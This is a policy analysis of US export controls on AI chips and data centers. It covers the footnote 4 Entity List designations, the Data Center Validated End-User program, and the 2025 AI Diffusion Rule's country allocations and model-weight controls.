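BIS also required a license for listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology when the supplier didn't know how advanced a plant was. It set no such requirement for suppliers who didn't know whether a customer's computer would reach 100 petaflops, unless the evidence was strong enough to count as knowledge.

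Under the January 2023 FAQs, each building is a separate facility, even where several share a campus and an address. If a building has both a restricted and an unrestricted production line, the control applies to the whole building.

The October rule required US persons to get a license to service foreign equipment at advanced chip plants in China, but this requirement did not extend to supercomputers. An American engineer who repaired a wholly foreign computer at a Chinese supercomputing center would have needed a license only under older rules, such as those on weapons of mass destruction.

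### Footnote 4

Section 744.23 required suppliers to find out what a customer was building. For 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List, BIS made the supplier's task easier by attaching a footnote, numbered 4, to their entries. They already needed a license for everything subject to the EAR. Under the footnote, that now included foreign-made goods that passed a technology test like the one for supercomputer parts, if the supplier knew either of two things:

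- A footnote 4 entity was a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser or end user.
- The goods would go into a part, component or piece of equipment that such an entity produced, bought or ordered, or would help to develop or produce it.

The second condition could apply to companies that never dealt with a footnote 4 entity. If Sugon ordered servers from another manufacturer, a Korean company that knowingly supplied memory chips for those servers could need a US license. Neither condition required a supercomputer or a minimum chip speed, so a foundry in Taiwan now needed a license to make even an ordinary processor for Phytium.

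Footnote 4 was modeled on the Huawei footnote but was stricter. Huawei's suppliers could use license exceptions for foreign-made goods that met the usual conditions, while footnote 4 required a license. BIS set a presumption of denial for most of the 28 entities, including the supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, which had received case-by-case review under the 2015 notice. Five AI companies kept case-by-case review for a few categories, such as goods for treating infectious disease.

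Sorted by their main activity, the 28 were:

| Type | Number | Members or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip developers | 9 | Phytium, Higon, Sunway Microelectronics, Changsha Jingjia Microelectronics |
| National supercomputing centers | 7 | Changsha, Guangzhou, Jinan, Shenzhen, Tianjin, Wuxi, Zhengzhou |
| AI and surveillance companies | 6 | SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Yitu, Intellifusion, Dahua |
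| Universities | 4 | NUDT, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beijing Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University |
| Supercomputer developers | 2 | Sugon, Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology |

BIS justified the footnote largely by citing supercomputers, writing that the organizations had computing facilities for designing stealth technology, space planes, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. That is plausible for NUDT and the national centers, but it's hard to see how it applies to all 28. Only seven were themselves computing sites. BIS had listed SenseTime, Megvii and several others in October 2019 over repression in Xinjiang, in a notice that also listed the region's public security bureau.

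### The December 2022 additions

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), effective December 16, the agency added 36 organizations, 35 in China and one in Japan. It gave footnote 4 to 21 of them:

| Organizations | Number | Footnote 4 | Reason BIS gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon companies, units of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, and others | 21 | Yes | Acquiring or trying to acquire US items to support China's military modernization |
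| Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center | 2 | No | The same |
| Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), its Japanese company and Hefei Core Storage Electronic | 3 | No | Risk of passing goods to listed companies, including Huawei and Hikvision |
| PXW Semiconductor Manufactory | 1 | No | Risk of passing goods to a listed company |
| Seven companies and institutes in aerospace, automation and related fields | 7 | No | Acquiring or trying to acquire US items for military modernization, with ties to work such as hypersonic weapons and missile parts |
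| Beijing UniStrong | 1 | No | Helping to export US electronics illegally to Iran for drones and missiles |
| Tianjin Tiandi Weiye | 1 | No | Surveillance in Xinjiang, and procurement for Iran's Revolutionary Guard |

License applications for all 36 organizations faced a presumption of denial. Ten of the 21 with a footnote 4 designation had Cambricon, an AI chip designer, in their names. Another seven had names linking them to CETC, a state-owned defense electronics group, or to its No. 28 Institute. BIS described all 21 as major AI chip research, manufacturing and sales entities that belonged to, or had close ties to, government organizations supporting China's military.

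For Cambricon, the footnote mainly affected slower chips. Under the October rule, a foundry that used US technology already needed a license to make a chip for China that matched the performance of an advanced AI chip. Footnote 4 extended this requirement to any chip such a foundry made for Cambricon.

YMTC, a maker of memory chips, got an ordinary listing. Its suppliers needed a license for US goods, but the listing didn't cover the wider set of foreign-made goods that footnote 4 did. BIS's stated concern was that YMTC might pass goods on to Huawei and Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, not that it was building AI chips. The October control on chip plants also applied to any YMTC plant that made memory with 128 or more layers.

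### Did December move the controls toward facilities?

The December additions can plausibly be read as a step toward controlling computing sites. BIS had introduced footnote 4 two months earlier, mainly with supercomputers in mind. The 21 entities included an institute of computing technology and CETC Cloud, which probably had more to do with running computers than with designing chips. A Chinese data center that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips might have turned to Cambricon, so restricting Cambricon's foundries could limit what the data center installed. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, wanted to restrict China's ability to use AI and "advanced computing" for military modernization and human rights abuses, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 36 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022).

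The notice gives this reading little support. BIS did not mention a particular computer or data center in its reasons for any of the 36 additions. Footnote 4 also applies regardless of where a chip ends up, so a foundry needed the same license for a Cambricon chip whether it was meant for a security camera or a data center. An unlisted data center that bought from unlisted suppliers faced no new license requirement. In a statement on the additions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) spoke of confronting China's efforts to obtain and use advanced technologies, including AI. Alper (2022), in *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*, reported the move as a broader crackdown on China's chip industry. That description seems right. BIS had first applied footnote 4 to supercomputing organizations and some AI companies, and in December it extended the footnote to more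 of the companies that supplied computing sites.

The main step from chips to computing sites in 2022 was October's supercomputer control. It mattered most for chips that the chip control did not cover. In 2022, exporting a chip to China required a license under the chip control only if the chip exceeded both a performance limit and a limit on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links that put it below the second limit. The A800 kept the A100's arithmetic speed, so between 5,100 and 10,300 of them, depending on which circuits are counted, were enough to qualify as a supercomputer. A supplier who knew that a customer was building a cluster of that size needed a license to sell A800s for it, but could sell the same chips for a smaller cluster without one.

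How well that limit worked depended on what suppliers knew. A buyer could split an order among several distributors so that each saw only part of the cluster. Unlike the security safeguard plans that buyers followed in the 1980s and 1990s, section 744.23 did not require the operator to register the site, report its size or allow inspections. BIS also offered operators no way to get a site approved in advance.

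## How did the Data Center Validated End-User program work?

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its license requirement for advanced AI chips from China and Macau to some 40 countries, including the Gulf states. The expanded requirement took effect on November 17 and applied to three country groups. Group D:1 covers countries of national security concern, such as Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Group D:4 covers countries of concern over missile technology, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Group D:5 covers countries under arms embargoes. The requirement did not apply to Israel, which is in D:4 but also in A:6, one of the exempt groups of allies and partners.

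BIS applied a presumption of approval to most buyers in the Gulf, so their likely problem was paperwork and waiting rather than refusal. Builders still didn't know when a license would arrive. A large data center takes deliveries over months or years, often from several suppliers, and each supplier needed its own license. The law firm King & Spalding noted in Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* that the requirements had raised the regulatory burden on companies building data centers with US technology in many countries.

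BIS offered these companies another route, the Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) program, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on October 2. The US government could approve the operator of a data center in advance, and suppliers could then ship approved items to that data center without applying for a license each time. BIS removed the program on November 19, 2026, as part of a wider rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

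### The original program and its record

BIS created the validated end-user (VEU) program in June 2007 to give advance approval to companies in China, and later opened it to companies in India. When it added data centers in 2024, it renamed the original program General VEU.

In October 2024, after 17 years, the list of approved companies had only 11 entries, ten in China and one in India. Nine of the ten in China were chipmakers or companies that supplied or served the chip industry, such as AMD, Applied Materials and Lam Research. The tenth was Boeing Tianjin Composites, which makes aircraft parts, and the Indian entry was a subsidiary of General Electric.

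Most of these approvals were narrow. Boeing's plant could receive certain machine tools only if they were accurate to no better than 13 microns. Lam Research's entry listed individual warehouses, some by building number, and allowed different goods at its warehouses than at its offices. A supplier therefore had to check the item and the address as well as the company.

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory-chip makers, had much broader approvals. From October 2023, Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi could receive anything subject to the EAR that they needed to make their memory chips, except extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest features on a chip. BIS also exempted both plants from provisions of section 744.23 on advanced chip plants. These approvals let the companies keep running advanced plants in China without the licenses they would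 otherwise have needed for even basic supplies.

BIS withdrew both approvals less than two years later. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on September 2, removed the Samsung and SK Hynix plants from the list, effective December 31. It also removed Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), a plant that Intel had sold to SK Hynix. BIS expected the three removals to result in 1,000 more license applications a year, a rough indication of how much paperwork the status had saved.

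The notice didn't accuse any of the three of breaking the rules and gave no reason for the decision. GovCon Exec's *BIS Ends Export Loophole Allowing Semiconductor Tech Shipments to China Without License* reports that BIS explained the decision elsewhere, calling the arrangement a Biden-era loophole that had never benefited a US-owned plant. That can be true only of the broad approvals of 2023, because the Dalian plant had a narrower approval from 2013, when Intel still owned it, and the program itself dates from the Bush administration.

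The withdrawals showed that a company planning a data center around the same kind of status could follow the rules for years and then lose its approval on 120 days' notice because a new administration disliked the policy.

### Applying under the October 2024 rule

Suppose an American cloud company planned a data center in Saudi Arabia and wanted to buy AI servers from two manufacturers. The cloud company could apply for Data Center VEU status itself, or either manufacturer could apply on its behalf. The US government could also propose a candidate, which could decline.

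The company first had to check that the location qualified. The program was open to data centers in any country for which advanced chips needed a license, except those in Group D:5. That group includes 22 of the roughly 40 countries, so about half were eligible. A data center in Germany didn't need the program because its suppliers generally didn't need a license for these chips. BIS usually treats Macau like China in its chip rules, but Macau is outside D:5 and this rule did not name it. On a literal reading, a data center there could have applied, though it's hard to imagine BIS approving the application.

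The exclusion depended on where the data center was, and the list of eligible destinations did not mention the operator's headquarters. A Chinese company with a data center in the Gulf could arguably have applied too, but it would have had little chance of approval because reviewers looked at an applicant's relationships with other companies, governments and militaries.

The approval could cover AI chips and any other item on the Commerce Control List that needed a license for the destination and was necessary for a data center, such as controlled networking or encryption equipment. It could not cover "600 series" items, which are mostly military goods, or anything BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons. The rule set no limit on the number of chips or their combined computing power.

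The company then made its case in the form of an advisory opinion request, which exporters normally use to ask BIS how the regulations apply to them. The request had to include:

- a list of the items, with their control numbers and the reasons the data center needed them;
- the company's ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments, militaries or organizations on the Entity List;
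- the data center's current and potential customers;
- an estimate of how much computing power each end use required;
- plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff access;
- a signed commitment to follow the program's rules and admit US officials for on-site reviews.

A company building a data center for one AI developer could easily have provided the customer list, but a public cloud company, whose customers can sign up online with a credit card, would have struggled to list its potential customers. The rule let an applicant omit the list because of a legal prohibition or "other such exceptional circumstances," but BIS did not explain whether an ordinary cloud business could count as exceptional.

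The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that the applicant's national government would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments. The regulation itself mentions only the country's export controls and its support for international export control agreements. BIS did not publish a model assurance or set a deadline for one, so our cloud company could have finished its paperwork and still had to wait for diplomats in Riyadh and Washington.

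The End-User Review Committee, which consists of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes other agencies, decided on applications. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* sets out its procedures. The committee had 30 days to decide once all its members had the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. Approval required a unanimous vote. A department that disagreed with the result could appeal to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy, as it could with a disputed license.

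The committee needed only a majority to withdraw an approval, fewer votes than it needed to grant one. The same committee manages the Entity List, where it adds organizations by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them.

If the committee approved the data center, BIS would send a letter listing the permitted items and conditions tailored to the site's risks. BIS said, for example, that the operator might have to keep out people who worked for organizations or countries of concern, let US officials inspect the site, or promise not to provide such organizations or countries with computing power "above prohibited thresholds." The rule didn't say what those thresholds were.

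That last condition would have let BIS limit remote use of the chips at an approved data center two years before it adopted a general rule on remote use. BIS had set similar limits in the security safeguard plans for older supercomputers.

### What an approved operator had to do

After an operator was approved, each supplier still had to get a written certification from it before making its first shipment. In it, the operator stated how it would use the goods and that it would comply with the program. The supplier also had to notify the operator in writing of what it was shipping under the authorization, either for each shipment or for several together. Both had to keep the records.

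The operator then had to report to BIS twice a year, by July 15 for the first half of the year and by January 15 for the second. As appropriate, its reports had to cover:

- its inventory of the items it had received under the program;
- when each item arrived and who received it;
- how it was using its computing power;
- its current customers and what they used the computing power for.

General VEU companies did not have to file regular reports of this kind. Under both programs, companies had to report goods they shipped from one foreign country to another, once a year for a General VEU and twice a year for a data center. BIS could also review records at the site, partly to detect misuse of computing resources, which could happen even if no chips left the building.

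The operator could use the items only at its own facilities in the authorized country. General VEU companies could also use a facility that they effectively controlled but did not own. BIS left that option out of the data center rule, which may have made the program awkward for companies that rent space in someone else's building, as is common in the industry.

The program also restricted moving the chips. Our cloud company could transfer servers between two of its own approved data centers in Saudi Arabia, but it would have needed a separate authorization to sell old servers to a company across the street or send them to another country. Similarly, a distributor in Riyadh could not use the program to sell servers already in its warehouse to the cloud company, because that would have been an in-country transfer between two companies.

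The operator had to tell BIS promptly about any important change to the information in its application, such as a new owner. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke all or part of an approval. Revocation would have stopped new deliveries under the program, but the rule had no procedure for recovering chips already in the data center.

Even without a revocation, an operator no longer had to follow the conditions on an item if BIS dropped the license requirement for it, although BIS could still review the operator's older records. The earlier safeguards on supercomputers had lapsed in much the same way.

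### How this differed from a license

A license covers what a particular supplier may send to a particular buyer. Data Center VEU status belonged to the operator and its site, and other suppliers could rely on it. For a data center in the Gulf, the main differences were:

| | Individual license | Data Center VEU status |
|---|---|---|
| What the government reviewed | A proposed sale, with its parties, goods and quantities | The operator, its site, its customers and its security |
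| Who could ship | The supplier that held the license | Any supplier of the approved items that met the program's conditions |
| Starting point for review | Presumption of approval for most buyers | No presumption |
| Role of the host government | Not a standard requirement | Expected to give assurances |
| Reports by the operator | Only if BIS made them a condition | Twice a year |
| On-site reviews | Only if BIS made them a condition or arranged a check | Agreed in advance |
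| Expiry | Normally after four years | No fixed date, but BIS could revoke it |

Applying was voluntary. If the committee turned down a data center, the operator remained eligible for licenses, and its suppliers could still seek them in the usual way. But a company would probably have worried that the officials who rejected its security plan would remember it when they reviewed its next license.

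The difference also affected when BIS learned about a shipment. A license application gives the quantity before anything moves, while the data center program's regular reports came afterwards. If a server arrived on January 1, the operator did not have to report it until July 15. American customs filings would show an export from the United States much sooner, but many AI chips and servers travel to the Gulf directly from Asia. BIS gave up some information about individual shipments in return for more about the data center that received them.

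### The exclusion of China

The new authorization was unavailable to end users in China and the other D:5 countries, as Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) notes. Some press coverage wrongly took the rule to mean that the United States had opened sales of AI chips to Chinese data centers.

Data centers in China were not eligible for the program. BIS listed the eligible destinations for data centers in a separate paragraph, which excluded Country Group D:5, a group that includes China. It also asked applicants how they would keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of their supply chains, which would have made little sense if the data centers could be in China. The mistake is understandable because BIS was expanding a program that had mainly served companies in China, and the amended regulation still listed China as an eligible destination, though only under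 General VEU.

General VEU, the older program, remained open to companies in China for civil uses. Its list included no data centers when the new rule took effect, and the rule did not loosen the program's terms.

### Arguments for and against approval in advance

BIS's main argument for the program was that one thorough review could replace many smaller ones. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, BIS expected the program to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity while reducing the licensing burden on industry. Andrew Lipman, a partner at the law firm Morgan Lewis, welcomed the program when it was new, predicting in Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?* that it would give foreign data centers a faster and easier way to get American AI components. He added that operators would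 have to follow the security and compliance procedures carefully.

The argument that the program saved time is strongest for an operator that kept expanding. A single approval could cover several years of purchases, and the operator could switch server manufacturers without waiting for the new one to get a license. An operator that bought all its equipment in one large order from one supplier would have saved less time, because it would have had to go through a longer review to avoid a single license application.

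The program also gave BIS a standard way to obtain information that the 2022 supercomputer control did not provide. Applicants for Data Center VEU status had to describe their sites and customers before receiving chips under the program, and they agreed in advance to on-site reviews. BIS could impose some of the same requirements through license conditions, as it had with supercomputers in the 1980s, but only one license at a time.

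Host-government assurances could have made the inspections more reliable, because a government that had already agreed to the terms would have found it harder to object as India did in 1986.

One of several good arguments against the program is that companies couldn't tell what would be enough to win approval. The committee could consider factors beyond those in the regulation, and BIS did not say how much weight each would get. BIS also planned to set conditions site by site in letters to the operators. This flexibility made sense, because a government laboratory in one country and a commercial cloud in another present different risks. But a company deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on a building needs to know the conditions first.

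Approval could also take longer than the 30-day deadline suggested. The 30 days began only when the application was complete, and each request for more information paused the count. Negotiations between governments had no time limit. Any of the four departments could then block approval in the committee. An operator with an urgent order might reasonably have preferred an ordinary license, especially since the policy for most applications in its country already favored approval.

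Preparing the application would have taken a lot of work. BIS used its standard paperwork estimate of 29.4 minutes per submission, which can't be realistic for an application containing a cybersecurity plan, a customer list and a supply chain plan. King & Spalding advised companies to expect a "considerable application process" and to have a comprehensive compliance plan ready. This burden favored large cloud companies, which already had compliance departments, over smaller local operators.

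The hardest problem was probably inspection. The rule called for periodic reviews of records, but it set no minimum number of site visits and did not provide for more inspectors. A visiting official could count servers and compare serial numbers with the inventory. To find out what the servers had been computing, the official would have needed access to logs, which the operator would usually have kept, and someone able to interpret them. Government auditors found a similar weakness in the 1990s, when checks on exported supercomputers could confirm where a machine was but not how its owner used it. The half-yearly reports would have helped inspectors decide where to look, but an operator that wanted to hide a customer could have left that customer out.

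On balance, Data Center VEU was better designed than individual licensing for overseeing a large data center that operates for years. Its advantage in practice would have depended on how quickly the committee worked and how often BIS inspected, and neither was really tested.

### Was any data center ever approved?

BIS expected ten applications under the rule but did not say over what period. There is no known public record that BIS approved any data center.

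Suppliers could ship under the program only to operators that BIS had named in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748 of the EAR, the published list of validated end-users, so an approval had to be public to be useful. The list contained no data centers when the program began. Any later approval should appear in a subsequent version, so the lack of a known approval suggests that there was none but doesn't prove it.

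On January 15, 2025, only 105 days after the program began, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which split the program into two new kinds of status, Universal and National VEU. To be approved under the October terms, even a company that applied on the first day would have needed the host government's assurances and all four departments' votes within those 105 days. Approved National VEUs were also to be listed in Supplement No. 7, according to *New BIS License Types C76*, a notice to exporters.

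In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, but it didn't formally do so for another 18 months. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* noted in early 2026 that the rules were still in the EAR. During this time, an operator would have had to prepare a long application for a status that BIS had already said it would abolish. It's not surprising if few or none applied, particularly when companies such as Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42 were seeking chips through licenses and agreements between governments.

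## How did the January 2025 rule ration data centers by place?

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most direct US attempt to decide which countries would host the world's AI computing capacity. The October 2024 program let BIS approve data centers abroad but set no limit on how many chips each site could receive. The new rule limited the number of chips a small buyer could get in a year, the number a country could get over three years, and the share of its chips an American cloud company could place abroad. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) contrasted this with the earlier controls, which it called a "simple line drawn around China and a small handful of countries."

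BIS released the rule on January 13, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, and until January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions for data centers.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send an advanced AI chip, or a computer containing one, anywhere in the world. Previously, exporters had needed a license only for some 40 countries and for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule so that the requirement covered chips made in Taiwan with US technology, wherever they were going. It then lifted the requirement for many buyers through license exceptions. A buyer's terms depended on where its data center was and where its parent company was headquartered.

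The rule gave its best terms to the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A buyer in one of these countries could get any number of chips without a license if its ultimate parent was also headquartered in one of them, so a Singaporean company's data center in Frankfurt did not qualify. The buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the list or rent those companies computing power for training the most advanced AI models. Once a buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send BIS the certificate.

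BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, which include China and Russia. All other countries formed a middle group that included India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and 19 of NATO's 32 members, such as Poland.

The rule changed more for some of these countries than for others. Polish companies could previously buy AI chips without a license but now faced a limit. Emirati companies had already needed licenses since 2023, and BIS now told them roughly how many chips it was willing to approve.

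### What could a country in the middle group buy?

The Low Processing Performance exception let a company in the middle group get up to 26.9 million TPP of chips, about 1,700 H100s, each calendar year without a license. The supplier had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that it was still under its limit. BIS added together the purchases of all companies with the same ultimate parent, so a company couldn't raise its limit by setting up subsidiaries.

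Each unrelated company had its own limit, so ten in one city could have received a total of 17,000 H100s a year. These chips apparently would not have counted toward the country's allocation, because BIS counted only licensed chips. A smuggler with several shell companies could have exploited this, although the certificates would have given BIS a record of the buyers.

Larger orders needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached 790 million TPP, and then deny further applications. This allocation covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

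790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s

Because BIS counted computing power rather than chips, the allocation covered fewer chips as they got faster. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, has a TPP of about 36,000 according to the company's published figures, so a country could have had about 22,000 of them.

Every country in the group had the same allocation, so India could buy no more chips than Luxembourg. BIS could double the allocation for a country whose government gave assurances that it would protect the chips, but no country had qualified when the rule came out. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the allocation, and neither did chips that had since failed or that the owner had sold.

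Applicants had to attach a purchase order or a firm contract, and licenses generally lasted one year instead of four. Both conditions would have made it harder for a company to reserve much of a country's allocation for chips it might never buy.

The regulation was unclear about whether the country allocation applied to an American company that wanted to build in Malaysia with ordinary licenses. One paragraph set a presumption of approval for any company headquartered in a listed country, without mentioning a limit. The next paragraph applied the allocation to any shipment to a country outside the list, such as Malaysia.

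### Universal and national approval

The allocation did not apply to approved data center operators. BIS split the October 2024 Data Center VEU program into Universal VEU (UVEU) and National VEU (NVEU) status.

A company was eligible for UVEU status if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a listed country. One approval let a company build data centers anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. The company had to tell BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data center and 60 days before it moved chips between countries. BIS could respond to a planned move by requiring a license or adding conditions.

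NVEU status was open to companies headquartered anywhere outside Macau and D:5, but each approval covered a single country, so an Emirati company that wanted to build at home and in Kenya needed two approvals. The rule was inconsistent about the host government's role. Under one passage, the United States "may" seek assurances before granting the status, but another made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. NVEU companies also had to give BIS a list of their current and potential customers. BIS had required this list from every applicant under the October program but dropped the requirement for UVEUs.

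For both kinds of status, the company that owned the chips had to apply. If a different company operated them, it needed its own approval. Within weeks of the rule, *New BIS License Types C76* gave exporters a customs filing code for shipments to each kind of approved company.

BIS limited how much computing power each NVEU could have installed in a country at any one time:

| Period | Ceiling per company per country (million TPP) | H100 equivalents |
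|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The rule gives these ceilings only in TPP, but they convert to H100s so neatly that BIS probably started from a number of chips. BIS wrote that it had studied how large a cluster developers would need to train the largest models and had set the ceilings about 12 months, "or one generation," behind that size.

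NVEU chips did not count toward the country allocation, and a country could have several NVEUs. Five of them could have installed 1.6 million H100s in one country by 2027. The limit of 50,000 therefore applied only to licensed sales to unapproved buyers, and the rule did not cap a country's total. A government that wanted more computing power had a strong reason to help its companies qualify.

### Where could a company put a million H100s?

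UVEUs had no ceiling in TPP. BIS instead limited where they could put their chips, as a share of everything that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Take an American UVEU with the equivalent of one million H100s, or about 15.8 billion TPP:

| Place | Limit | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All listed countries, including the United States | At least 75% | At least 750,000 |
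| All countries outside the list together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one country outside the list | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company could have kept all its chips at home, because chips in the United States counted toward the 75 percent floor. If it had kept only the minimum of 500,000 there, it would have had to put at least 250,000 more in allied countries such as Japan or France. It could have put the remaining 250,000 in the middle group of countries, but it would have needed at least four of them, because three could hold only 210,000 in total.

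The 7 percent limit would have mattered most to companies planning very large sites in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. To put 200,000 H100s in the Emirates, an American UVEU would have had to own about 2.9 million worldwide (200,000 ÷ 0.07). At the limit, each additional chip in the Emirates would have required about 13 more elsewhere.

An Emirati company with NVEU status could have had 100,000 H100s in the UAE by the end of 2025, regardless of what it owned elsewhere. The American company in our example was allowed only 70,000 there, so it might have preferred to rent from the Emirati company. A German UVEU had to stay within the 25 and 7 percent limits, but the 50 percent minimum for American companies didn't apply to it.

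BIS also restricted what companies could do with these chips. Without its permission, UVEUs and NVEUs could not train a model above the rule's compute threshold in a country outside the list, or rent chips to a company from outside the list to train such a model. A company could still use the 70,000 H100s in the Emirates to answer users' questions, train smaller models, or fine-tune a large one, as long as the fine-tuning took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training.

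### Why did the rule control model weights?

Chip limits do little to contain a model that someone else has already trained, because its weights fit on ordinary storage devices and can be sent abroad over the internet. BIS therefore added model weights to the Commerce Control List under a new entry, 4E091. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, these would have been the first export controls on AI model weights anywhere.

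The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For a simple model in which every weight takes part in every calculation, BIS used this estimate:

training operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data, which for a language model are fragments of words. For each piece, training takes two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to calculate corrections to the weights. A model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion pieces of data therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold.

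BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay below the threshold by training a new model, with fewer operations, on text that a larger model had written. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train that model too.

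The rule exempted models with published weights. BIS knew of no such model above the threshold and judged that, for now, their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, reasoning that no one would have much reason to steal a weaker one. The threshold would therefore have risen as published models improved.

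Exporting controlled weights required a license for every country, but BIS made an exception based on who held the weights and where:

- A company headquartered in a listed country could receive them in any listed country.
- It could also keep them elsewhere, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, if the facility met the rule's main security conditions.
- A company headquartered outside the list needed a license, and BIS would presume denial.

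An American developer could thus have stored its best model in its own secure data center in India but could not have given a copy to an Indian cloud company. Similarly, an approved operator such as an Emirati NVEU could not have stored controlled weights in its own building in Abu Dhabi, even if the building met every security condition.

Indian and Emirati customers could still use the model over the internet, because BIS put no new restriction on that. BIS wanted to control where weights and large clusters were located while leaving access to their output open.

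The control also covered models trained abroad. Under a new foreign direct product rule, BIS treated a data center's AI chips like factory machines, so weights produced with chips subject to the EAR were also subject to the EAR. A French company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed US permission to give the weights to a customer in Brazil.

BIS also warned American cloud providers about customers that were US subsidiaries of companies from countries not on the list. If such a customer trained a controlled model in the United States, it might well send the weights to its parent company abroad. The provider was supposed to ask about this, and could have faced liability for aiding a violation.

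### BIS's reasons for limits by place

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by citing US intelligence assessments that advanced AI could aid cyberattacks and mass surveillance and help people without expert training develop chemical or biological weapons. It argued that any export of chips or model weights, even to a reliable company in an allied country, increased the risk of theft or diversion. It also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed.

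BIS also accepted that much of the economic and social benefit of AI would be lost if trusted foreign companies couldn't get chips or models, and that American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead. But it wanted AI to spread slowly enough that the government could study each generation of models before the most advanced weights and largest clusters went abroad.

BIS said it had listed countries whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. It did not publish an assessment of each country, so the rule does not explain why Spain qualified and Poland did not.

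An H100 that runs at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 1,700 of them, the limit under the exception for small orders, would need nearly five years to reach 10^26 operations, so the exception was safely below the level that concerned BIS. The full country allocation of 50,000 H100s would need about two months if they were all in one cluster. A model trained with 10^26 operations would have been close to the best in 2025, but BIS expected leading developers to multiply the scale of their training runs every year, so it might have been well behind by 2027.

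### Objections

Under the Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that its own rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." The objection is strong for allies. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were left out of the top tier, although they share a single market with the ten that were in it. A data center company choosing between Germany and Poland would have had a new reason to prefer Germany, even if chips were just as safe in Poland.

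The drafters answered that a government could double its country's allocation by offering assurances, and that its companies could apply for NVEU status. But the assurances depended on negotiations with Washington, and even a doubled allocation would have been a limit that Poland hadn't had before.

The administration also said that the rule would burden companies and stifle innovation. Nvidia and some other AI companies had opposed it, according to Kharon. BIS had expected the worldwide requirement to produce only 800 additional submissions in total. That estimate is plausible if most buyers used the exceptions, but it leaves out much of the work. An American cloud company would have had to check its percentages before each new foreign project and plan sites around them years in advance. BIS had tried to ease this burden by delaying compliance for four months and publishing the NVEU ceilings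 through 2027. The ceilings gave companies more certainty than the October 2024 program, under which BIS set conditions for each site.

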